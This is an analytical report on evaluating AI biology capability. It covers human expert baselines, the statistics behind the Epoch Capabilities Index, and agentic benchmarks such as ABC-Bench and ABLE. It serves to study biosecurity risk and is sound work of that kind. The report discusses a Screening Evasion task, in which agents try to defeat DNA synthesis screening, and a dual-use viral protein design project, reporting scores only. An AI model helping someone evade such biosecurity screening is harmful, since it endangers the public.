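These problems are common well beyond virology. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then used it to review 115 baselines from evaluations of general AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support robust comparisons between people and models, even though developers and researchers often use them to claim "super-human" performance.

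*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological tests, has more specific requirements. Developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. They should also give the human results, describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and note any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

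The table below applies these requirements to the VCT, grouped by the three stages that Wei and colleagues use. It adds pay, time and the number of questions per person, which the calculations above show are important.

| Stage | What a reader needs to know | Public information on the VCT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Who counts as an expert | At least one year of graduate-level research; average just under six |
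| Design | How the team found them | A virology conference and email |
| Design | Which questions each expert got | A subset to fit their declared expertise, with none they had written or reviewed |
| Carrying out | Resources | Internet access; individual work |
| Carrying out | Time and pay | Not in SecureBio's account |
| Reporting | Number of test-takers | 57 or 68 contributors to the test; no separate number of test-takers in SecureBio's account |
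| Reporting | Questions per expert | Not in SecureBio's account |
| Reporting | Human and model results | Average accuracy for experts, accuracy on the full test for models, and a percentile on shared questions |

SecureBio's account is a blog post about a longer paper, which may include details the post omits. The VCT is well designed. It matches questions to experts' specialities and keeps experts from answering questions they wrote, and both precautions make the comparison fairer. The post's omissions affect the two headline numbers differently. The missing details about time and pay matter mostly for the 22.1%, because both affect how hard the average expert tried. The missing counts of test-takers and of questions each one answered matter mostly for the 94%, because readers can't work out the percentile's margin of error without them.

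## Putting tests from different years on one scale, 2025 to 2026

The virologists' scores give a reference point on one test but don't link it to any other. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) proposed linking tests by putting models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, using only existing results. Three of the five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

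Epoch AI uses the method to publish the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale of general capability. According to Epoch's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and models get higher values for doing well on the harder ones.

### From exam questions to whole benchmarks

The method adapts item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together. A score of 60% could come from a strong pupil who took a hard test or a weak pupil who took an easy one. But if some pupils took both tests, an examiner can work out how much harder one was and adjust for that when comparing everyone else.

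For a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$, Ho and colleagues use the formula:

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the expected score is 50%. $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve.

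A benchmark score rises steadily with a model's capability only when that capability is near the benchmark's difficulty. Models far below that level score close to zero, or close to the guessing rate if the questions are multiple choice, and models far above it score close to 100%. As Epoch AI explains, a bad model and an extremely bad one can therefore both score 0% on the same test.

The slope reflects how much the questions within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If each question follows the formula with a slope of 1 and all are equally hard, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over 2.8 units of capability. If half the questions are instead three units easier and half are three units harder, the same rise takes 6.8 units. A benchmark with questions of mixed difficulty is therefore worse at separating models of similar capability, but useful over a wider range of models.

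Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

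Standard item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark. Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so this let them include many more tests. However, it also makes the weight of a set of questions depend partly on how they are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight without adding any questions.

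### How shared test-takers link an old test to a new one

The three hypothetical models from the earlier comparison of raw scores can now go on one scale. Model A scored 70% on the old test and did not take the new one. B scored 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. C scored 92% and 60%. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a test from the model's score $p$:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

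The arithmetic is simpler if we ignore guessing, give both tests a slope of 1 and set the old test's difficulty to 0. A's score of 70% on the old test then puts it at $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, and B's score of 90% puts it at 2.20. B's score of 20% on the new test puts it 1.39 below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 3.58. C's score of 60% on the new test puts it 0.41 above that difficulty, at 3.99.

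A and C are now 3.14 units apart, even though A never took the new test. The formula also predicts that A would have scored about 6% on it.

The calculation has not yet used C's score on the old test. It predicts 98%, but C scored only 92%, so the two slopes can't both be 1 if the formula is to reproduce every score. A real fit estimates a slope for each test. Doing that here changes C's position a great deal:

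| Calculation | A | B | C | Slope of new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes, ignoring C's old score | 0.85 | 2.20 | 3.99 | 1.0 |
| Free slopes, C at 92% on the old test | 0.85 | 2.20 | 2.44 | 7.3 |
| Free slopes, C at 95% on the old test | 0.85 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 2.4 |

With free slopes, C's lead over B depends entirely on the old test, where both models are near the ceiling. Three more percentage points for C on that test would triple its lead. Two shared models are too few to link the tests reliably. A good link needs many models with mid-range scores on both. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

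### Where the zero and the unit come from

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Its predictions stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you divide them all by ten and multiply every slope by ten. The scores therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the analysts have to choose both.

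Researchers set the scale with anchors, which are models or benchmarks whose values they choose. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Epoch's index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any other model's capability $C$ on the original scale converts as follows:

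$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

With the paper's numbers, one original unit equals $20/0.84$, or about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 becomes 125.0, and o3's 2.51 becomes 146.7. Epoch's September 2026 values for these two models, based on a larger set of scores, were 126.2 and 147.1.

Epoch AI says it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. The scale has no maximum, and an ECI of zero doesn't mean a model has no ability.

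### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The researchers estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, a total of 255 values before they fixed the anchor.

The fit uses least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The calculation takes several seconds at most and uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it.

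Least squares gives a single best value for each model's capability, so the uncertainty has to be estimated separately. To set the length of the error bars, Ho and colleagues moved a model's capability away from its best value until the total error rose by 5%. The bars show how tightly the scores constrain the capability value, but they don't give the probability that the true value lies within them.

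Epoch at first used bootstrapping to calculate intervals for the public index. It drew a new set of scores at random from the real ones, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and repeated the whole fit. Repeating this many times gave many values for each model, and the middle 90% formed its interval.

Epoch AI used 500 such samples in an analysis of ECI data from 1 September 2026. These are some of the values from that analysis:

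| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
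| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

The anchors have no interval because Epoch fixed their values. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to the anchors, which helps explain why GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, has a much narrower interval than Claude Fable 5. Some bootstrap intervals were very lopsided. For example, Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. This may be because a random draw can leave out the most informative scores of a model that has few scores.

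Epoch replaced this procedure with a Bayesian model in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, lists a report on the change by Emilia Álvarez and Barry, dated 4 November 2026. The values in the table come from the September analysis, which still used the older bootstrapping method. SecureBio's biology index also predates the change.

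A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and uses the data to calculate how likely each combination of values is. Epoch gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat starting ranges, so the scores largely determine the result. For slopes and noise, it also estimates the typical values across all benchmarks. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope near the typical one unless those scores strongly support a different slope.

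The fit needs a description of how far real scores stray from the formula. Epoch uses the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and gives it this standard deviation:

$$\text{SD} = 2\,\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise when the expected score is 50%. This $\sigma_b$ is a number, unlike the logistic function $\sigma$. Epoch starts by assuming that a typical $\sigma_b$ is about 0.1. At that value, actual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, but 2.8 points when it is 98%.

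A test with only 25 questions would have the same amount of chance variation. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so $\sigma_b$ must also cover other reasons a model's score differs from its expected score, such as particular strength in one subject or an unusual harness.

Epoch reports the average of the plausible values for each model's capability as its ECI, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Under Epoch's statistical model, the capability has a 90% probability of lying in this interval. The fit also gives joint results for any two models, so Epoch can calculate how likely one is to be ahead of the other, which can't be done from the separate intervals alone. In the September table, the intervals for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 overlap almost completely, but their errors may be related because both depend on many of the same tests and anchors.

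The new method is also stricter about which models it includes. The index previously required at least four benchmark scores for each model. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, which converts scores to a common range. Epoch also keeps a qualifying model's scores outside that range. The rule excludes models for which nearly all the tests were far too easy or far too hard, even if they took many tests.

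### What one percentage point is worth

ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21 make it possible to work backwards from a single score. A score of 72% gives:

$$C = 145.4 + \frac{1}{0.21}\ln\frac{0.72}{0.28} \approx 149.9$$

So a model with this score would have an ECI of about 150 if nothing else were known about it. The table shows the same calculation for other scores and how much one more percentage point would add to the ECI.

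| Score | Implied ECI | Effect of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 | 0.2 |
| 72% | 149.9 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 155.9 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 159.4 | 1.1 |
| 98% | 163.9 | 3.3 |

One percentage point hardly matters near the middle of a test's score range, but the step from 98% to 99% corresponds to about 3.3 ECI points, nearly as much as the leading models gained in three months at the pace Epoch measured in September 2026. On a test with 100 questions, one lucky answer or one mistake in the answer key would change the score by one percentage point.

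Errors in the answer key also limit how high a model can score, and the formula doesn't account for this. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, which implies an ECI of 164 however capable the model is. The formula can match a perfect score only with infinite capability, so Epoch treats scores above 99.9% as 99.9%. It also treats scores below 0.1% as 0.1%.

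In the full fit, a model's other scores greatly reduce these jumps. Suppose a model scores 98% on ARC-AGI and 50% on a harder test with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope. With difficulties and slopes held fixed, least squares puts the model at about 160.1. Raising its ARC-AGI score to 99% moves this estimate by only 0.03 points, a hundredth of the change that ARC-AGI alone would imply. Least squares measures errors in percentage points of score, and near the ceiling even a large change in capability barely affects the expected score, so moving the model's estimate would do little to reduce the error.

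Scores on nearly saturated tests have more influence in Epoch's Bayesian fit than they would under least squares, because the fit models less noise near the ceiling. With $\sigma_b$ at 0.1 on both tests, the extra percentage point moves the most likely capability by about 0.4, which is still much less than 3.3. This added influence makes the rule about four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 important, since the rule ensures that every model also has scores from the range where tests are most informative.

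### Can one number describe a model?

The formula gives each model a single capability value for all kinds of tasks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not literally true and say they made it for simplicity. They checked how much it matters by comparing each model's actual scores with the formula's predictions.

The measure they used, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. So one number accounts for most of the differences between models, but the errors are large. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an $R^2$ of 0.81 means the predictions are typically off by about 11 points. These figures also somewhat overstate the accuracy of the predictions, which come from a fit to the same scores.

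Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models work out a location from images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimised for different skills. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found that two components explained most of the variation. One was close to general capability, and the other combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

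Newer models still show such differences. On 16 September 2026, Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the general index. On Epoch's separate scale for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. So a two-point lead on the general index is a poor guide to which model is better at a particular kind of work.

For biology, the choice of tests matters as much as the formula. The paper's benchmarks include general science questions, such as GPQA Diamond, but no test devoted to laboratory biology. The residuals can show that a model is unusually strong or weak only in subjects that the benchmarks cover.

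### New tests, mixed harnesses and moving values

Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When a hard test first appears, most models score close to zero, where the curve is almost flat, so their scores show that the test is hard but not how hard. If the best model scores 2%, the formula places the test's difficulty 19 ECI points above that model with a slope of 0.21, or 49 points above it with a slope of 0.08. Until some models score well, there is little evidence about which slope is right.

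If the fit overestimates a test's difficulty, the first models to do reasonably well on it may also get values that are too high, and those values may fall when more results come in. The Bayesian method can't supply the missing scores, but it should make the uncertainty more visible.

Differences between test harnesses are another source of error. Epoch ran five of the paper's benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but the other scores came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same setup for every model. Where a model had several results under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. That could favour popular models, because they have more attempts and so more chances of a high score.

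A change of harness that raises a score from 50% to 60% has the same effect on the fit as a real improvement. Taken alone, it would add 1.9 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5.1 on WeirdML, because WeirdML's curve is shallower, so the same gain in score corresponds to a larger gain in capability. The model's other scores would again reduce the effect, unless many of them had the same advantage.

Developers can also choose which results to publish, or train a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch tries to limit selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It has less protection against training for the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models. If so, the index would understate how far they trail the leading closed models.

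The values of old models also change, even when nobody tests them again. New results alter the estimated difficulties and slopes, and these alter every capability that depends on them. An earlier table from Epoch AI, whose newest model dates from September 2025, comes from a fit to 1,123 scores. Here is how some of its values compare with those of September 2026:

| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI on 1 September 2026 |
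|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 138.0 | 139.7 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |

Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, fell by six points, although its new interval of 81 to 102 includes the old value. The change for o3 is smaller but matters more in practice. GPT-5's lead over o3 shrank from 5.8 points in the earlier table to 2.9 a year later. Refitting may not explain all of this, because the earlier table has separate rows for different settings of o3 and GPT-5, while the later one has a single row for each model. Even so, comparisons between models are more reliable when both values come from the same edition of the index, because subtracting an old model's value in last year's table from a new model's current value mixes progress with revisions.

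### What a distance on the scale means

An ECI value is abstract, so Ho and colleagues tried to relate capability to something more concrete, a model's time horizon. This is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had published time horizons for a range of models on software tasks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of those models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85.

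They repeated the comparison with individual benchmarks in place of the combined scale. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. These results are more informative than the 0.85 alone, because newer models tend to have both higher capability and longer time horizons, so some correlation would appear even if the two measured quite different skills. The same trend affects the individual benchmarks, but the combined scale still did better than most of them.

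The fitted line for a model with capability $C$ on the paper's scale is:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The time horizon doubles when $C$ rises by $\ln 2/3.69$, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. This is consistent with Epoch's statement that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling when the index launched. But the time horizons come from software tasks, so we can't infer that 5 points would double the length of a biology experiment a model could handle.

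Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. In the formula, both rises multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 8 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. The objection seems right, because the equal spacing depends on the assumed S-curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another while keeping the models in the same order.

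The order of models is therefore more reliable than claims about how fast they improve. In its September analysis, Epoch found that the best ECI value rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, up from 6 points a year before. Ho and colleagues had already found that the pace nearly doubled after around April 2024. In tests on simulated data, their method for finding such changes usually detected a doubling within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace was constant. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation.

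## Tests in which AI agents do biology tasks, 2025 to 2026

Epoch's formula accepts any score between 0 and 1, however the testers calculated it. A score of 60% on a question set means the model answered 60% of the questions correctly, but on an agentic benchmark it may mean the model did 60% of every task without finishing any of them.

In a typical agentic test, the model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message, corrects the program and submits a result, which grading software checks against a list of conditions. A model with all the relevant biological knowledge can still fail by misusing a tool, stopping too early or not checking its work. Question sets can't detect these failures. SecureBio has built two agentic benchmarks, ABC-Bench and ABLE.

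### ABC-Bench and its experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on three tasks, running each model ten times per task. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a synthesis company can make and a laboratory can join back together. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Screening Evasion measures whether an agent could defeat the checks that synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA, and the team withheld the instructions for this task. The first two tasks are everyday jobs in molecular biology, but all three match steps someone would need to take to obtain a dangerous sequence.

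The grading software gives partial credit for each condition a submission meets. For the robot task, it checks whether the program loads the right equipment, calculates the right volumes, moves the right liquids and incubates the mixture correctly.

For the expert baseline, the team recruited people with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They needed at least one year of molecular biology work and two years of programming in Python. They received $200 per task and had up to five hours to complete each one without AI help. In total, they spent 175 hours. The model scores below exclude runs in which the model refused, and only four models answered enough of the screening task to receive a score on it.

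| Task | Experts | Expert average | Lowest to highest model score | Models that beat every expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 33% | 70% to 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 22% | 39% to 78% | 1 of 4 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 20% | 51% to 100% | 6 of 8 |

Every model with a score beat the median expert on every task, but on Fragment Design the median expert must have scored zero or nearly zero. Liu and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.6 at the 92nd percentile, above 11 of the 12 experts, even though it had a perfect score on the runs it didn't refuse, so the twelfth expert must have had a perfect score too. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% and was at the 58th percentile, while Qwen3.5 scored 76% and was at the 92nd, so another four experts must have scored about 75%. Those five experts' scores add up to about 4 points, which is the total for all twelve, since their average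 was 0.33. That leaves almost no points for the other seven, who include the median expert.

The same calculation for the screening task also puts the bottom seven of thirteen experts close to zero, so on these two tasks an agent could beat the median expert by getting very little right. The comparison with the best expert is more informative. On Fragment Design, the best expert equalled the best model. On the screening task, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat every expert. On the robot task, the best expert scored between 57% and 73%, below six of the models.

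In an earlier version of *ABC-Bench*, from 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was the best model, averaging 53% across the three tasks. In the 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 91%. Some of that rise may come from the team's revisions to the instructions and grading between versions. The expert comparison also changed. In the 2025 version, Grok 3 outscored every expert on Fragment Design, so no expert could have had a perfect score on that task.

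### Why the screening task was harder

The four models with scores on all three tasks averaged 85% on Fragment Design, 70% on the robot task and 55% on the screening task. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the availability of published instructions. Textbooks and papers describe how to design DNA fragments for assembly, and the robot's manufacturer publishes a programming guide. An agent that can find and follow these sources has most of what it needs for those two tasks. No published procedure covers the screening task, so the agent has to devise its own approach. The team concludes that models are weaker at creative biology than at applying established methods.

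This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. The screening task's grader also checks nearly everything the Fragment Design grader checks, plus the screening itself, so a model could score lower simply because there is more to get wrong. The pattern also varies between models; Qwen3.5, for example, scored 57% on both the screening task and the well-documented robot task. A better test would pair tasks of similar length and complexity, one with a published procedure and one without.

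### A laboratory check of the robot code

A program that works in a simulator can still fail on a laboratory bench. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real robot to see whether they would work. The robot was an OpenTrons Flex, not the OT-2 used in the benchmark.

A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, live webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, the location of each reagent and the concentration of the DNA. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to load, the assistant pasted the exact error message to the model and asked for a correction. Most of these errors were wrong equipment names or wrong gripper commands, and the model fixed each in one attempt. Once a program loaded, the assistant ran it unchanged.

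The team did this three times, and DNA sequencing confirmed the correct product each time. The result supports the view that the benchmark measures something real, because the model had to get the volumes and the order of the steps right for the DNA to assemble. But three successes in three attempts would still occur 5% of the time if the true success rate were only 37%. The DNA was also an easy case. It was the kit's positive control, a sample that the manufacturer supplies because it should assemble if the procedure is followed correctly.

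The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its own work in the benchmark, although it had the simulation software to do so, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept trying the program until it loaded. The assistant contributed no biology to the programs, but the experiment still tested a model working with a competent helper in an equipped laboratory. Trials with people would be needed to find out whether novices could get similar results.

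### ABLE and the use of biological AI models

Biologists increasingly rely on specialised AI models, such as AlphaFold3, which predicts a protein's shape. These models often take expertise to operate, which a general-purpose agent might supply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that testing either alone would miss.

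Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested the combination on a dual-use protein design project in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. ABLE has one planning task and eight tasks that carry out the plan, from finding a protein structure in a public database to choosing among finished designs. The team did not disclose the virus or the targeted properties. Each task includes any correct answers the agent needs from earlier steps, so a mistake in one task does not affect later ones.

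The team ran 15 models ten times on each task. Seven models refused every task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the other eight. Eleven specialists in protein design and related fields attempted three of the nine tasks. They had one hour for the plan, four hours to run a design model and two hours to choose among designs.

| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
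| Write a plan | 55% | 88% | 88% |
| Run a protein design model | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Choose the best designs | 70% | 90% | 92% |

The experts did best, relative to the models, on the most practical of the three tasks. Their score for planning was low, perhaps partly because an AI grader checked each plan against a list of steps and details, and a specialist with an hour to spend may leave out a step that any colleague would take for granted.

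The models scored lowest on tasks that no expert attempted. The best score on one of these, developing a design strategy, was 30%, and it is unknown whether specialists would score higher. ABLE therefore supports comparing models with experts on planning, tool use and interpretation, but not on the project as a whole.

ABLE also exposed failures that had little to do with biology. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 29% on the design-model task but 97% on the runs in which it did not stop early, which implies that it kept going in only about three runs out of ten. Kimi K2's score rose from 48% to 96% when early stops were excluded. Better software around these models might have fixed much of the problem, so their low scores are weak evidence that they lack the underlying skill. High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had the best score on a task that called for research in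 published papers, yet it made little or no use of its tools. Cai and colleagues think it may have been reciting from its training data, in which case the task tested its recall instead of its ability to do research.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that seven agents could handle initial interactions with biological tools, which is consistent with ABLE's results on basic tool use. They called for targeted tests of whether agents can design things with these tools.

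### What partial credit measures

Partial credit lets a benchmark measure progress before any model can complete the task. On one of ABLE's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 never had a perfect run but averaged 48%. If Cai and colleagues had counted only perfect runs, it would have scored the same as a model that got everything wrong.

The drawback is that an average can look much better than the work it describes. Suppose a task has four conditions and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it meets all four only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the time. Over a whole project the gap becomes far larger. Cai and colleagues estimate the chance of completing ABLE's eight practical tasks without a flaw by multiplying the share of perfect runs, $s_i$, on each:

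$$P(\text{whole project}) = \prod_{i=1}^{8} s_i$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives

$$1 \times 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

so it would complete the project about 3% of the time, although its average score on the same eight tasks was 82%. For Claude Sonnet 4, with an average of 81%, the product is zero.

The product of the scores is probably too pessimistic about useful results. It counts anything short of a perfect score as ruining the project, but a slightly worse choice at one step may still lead to a workable design, and an agent or its user could notice a problem and go back. It is also imprecise, since each factor comes from only ten runs. The average is too optimistic, because half of it comes from four easy tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro was perfect.

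Average score and number of perfect runs can rank models differently. On the design-model task, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher average than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini had five perfect runs to Claude's four. The experts had the same average as Claude, and about half of their attempts were perfect. Which measure matters more depends on whether an almost correct result is useful.

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* is a set of 129 problems in biological data analysis, scored with no partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7%, up from 12.0% for GPT-5.5, and the strongest model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 16.0%. The models often completed substantial parts of the analysis, but they would notice a warning sign in the data and then carry on with a method it should have ruled out. Partial credit for noticing these signs would have raised their scores without making their final answers more reliable.

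If a team switches from all-or-nothing scoring to partial credit, scores rise and the formula for Epoch's index gives the benchmark a lower difficulty, although the task is the same.

### Two other human baselines

Human baselines are rare in agentic benchmarks, according to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from outside biology. Collecting them takes far longer than collecting people's answers to questions. Two biology benchmarks from 2026 include human baselines, and each defines them differently from ABC-Bench.

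Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 problems in which an agent receives real biological data and must work out a fact about it, such as which organ the cells came from or which gene a researcher had switched off. The answers come from how the experiment was done or from a separate laboratory test, so a problem can have a reliable answer even if no expert can find it. This avoids a difficulty Donoughe raised about tests whose answer keys depend on experts.

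Up to five specialists tried each of the 99 problems, and 76 were solved by at least one specialist. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the other 23, on average over five tries. This is impressive, but it doesn't require abilities that no human has, because another specialist might also have solved some of those 23. If each specialist had a 25% chance on every problem, five of them would leave about 24 of the 99 unsolved, and a sixth with the same ability would solve about a quarter of those. Real problems differ in difficulty, so a sixth specialist would probably solve a smaller share of the problems the first five had missed.

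Reliability also fell on the unsolved problems. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview analyse the results of earlier Claude models. Of the problems in the first group that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of five tries. Of those in the second group, it solved 44% that often and another 44% only once or twice. A scientist who did not already know the answer would have trouble telling those occasional successes from the failures.

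Anthropic wrote the benchmark and tested its own models on it, but others can now run it. Vals AI, which publishes a ranking of models from several companies, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 60.0% and Reflection's Beam at 42.6%.

*Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) introduced BioDesignBench, a set of 76 protein design tasks scored on a 100-point scale. On Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench* leaderboard, the human expert baseline is 61.2, compared with 60.4 for DeepSeek V3, 55.6 for GPT-5 and 54.2 for a fixed sequence of software steps with no AI agent. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

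DeepSeek V3 and the expert baseline had nearly equal overall scores but opposite strengths. On a sample of 18 tasks, the experts earned 18.3 of 20 possible points for choosing suitable tools, and DeepSeek V3 earned 13.4. For the predicted quality of the designs, the experts earned 11.1 of 35 possible points and DeepSeek V3 earned 16.1. Giving more weight to results and less to method would have put the agent clearly ahead. However, software predicts the quality, and a protein with a good predicted score may not work in a laboratory.

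Kim and Romero found that agents checked their designs far less thoroughly than experts did. The experts scored 56.7 on the 18 tasks. Requiring agents to check every candidate with at least three kinds of measure raised DeepSeek V3's score from 58.7 to 68.1 and GPT-5's from 46.8 to 62.7. But GPT-5 gained almost as much, 14.7 points, when it did a similar amount of checking with only a narrow range of measures, so variety explains little of its improvement. For both models, changing the instructions moved the score by more than the original gap between the model and the experts.

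### Time limits, instructions and familiar software

Experts made 34 scored attempts and two incomplete ones in ABC-Bench. If the 175 hours cover all 36, the attempts averaged almost five hours each, which suggests that many experts reached the five-hour limit. A biologist who has never used a particular robot has to spend part of that time learning it, while an agent can read the robot's programming guide in seconds. The biologist might do much better with a second day. The experts were also paid for reasonable effort regardless of their results, so they had little financial reason to keep checking their work.

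Time limits can lower agents' scores too. In its bioinformatics tests, *Scientific Agents* (2026) stopped any run that reached 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and scored it zero. Such a test measures what an agent can do within those limits, and it gives the same score to an agent that is slow but correct as to one that is making no progress. A fair comparison needs limits that let both agents and human experts finish, though not necessarily equal times, since an hour of a specialist's work costs far more than an hour of an agent's.

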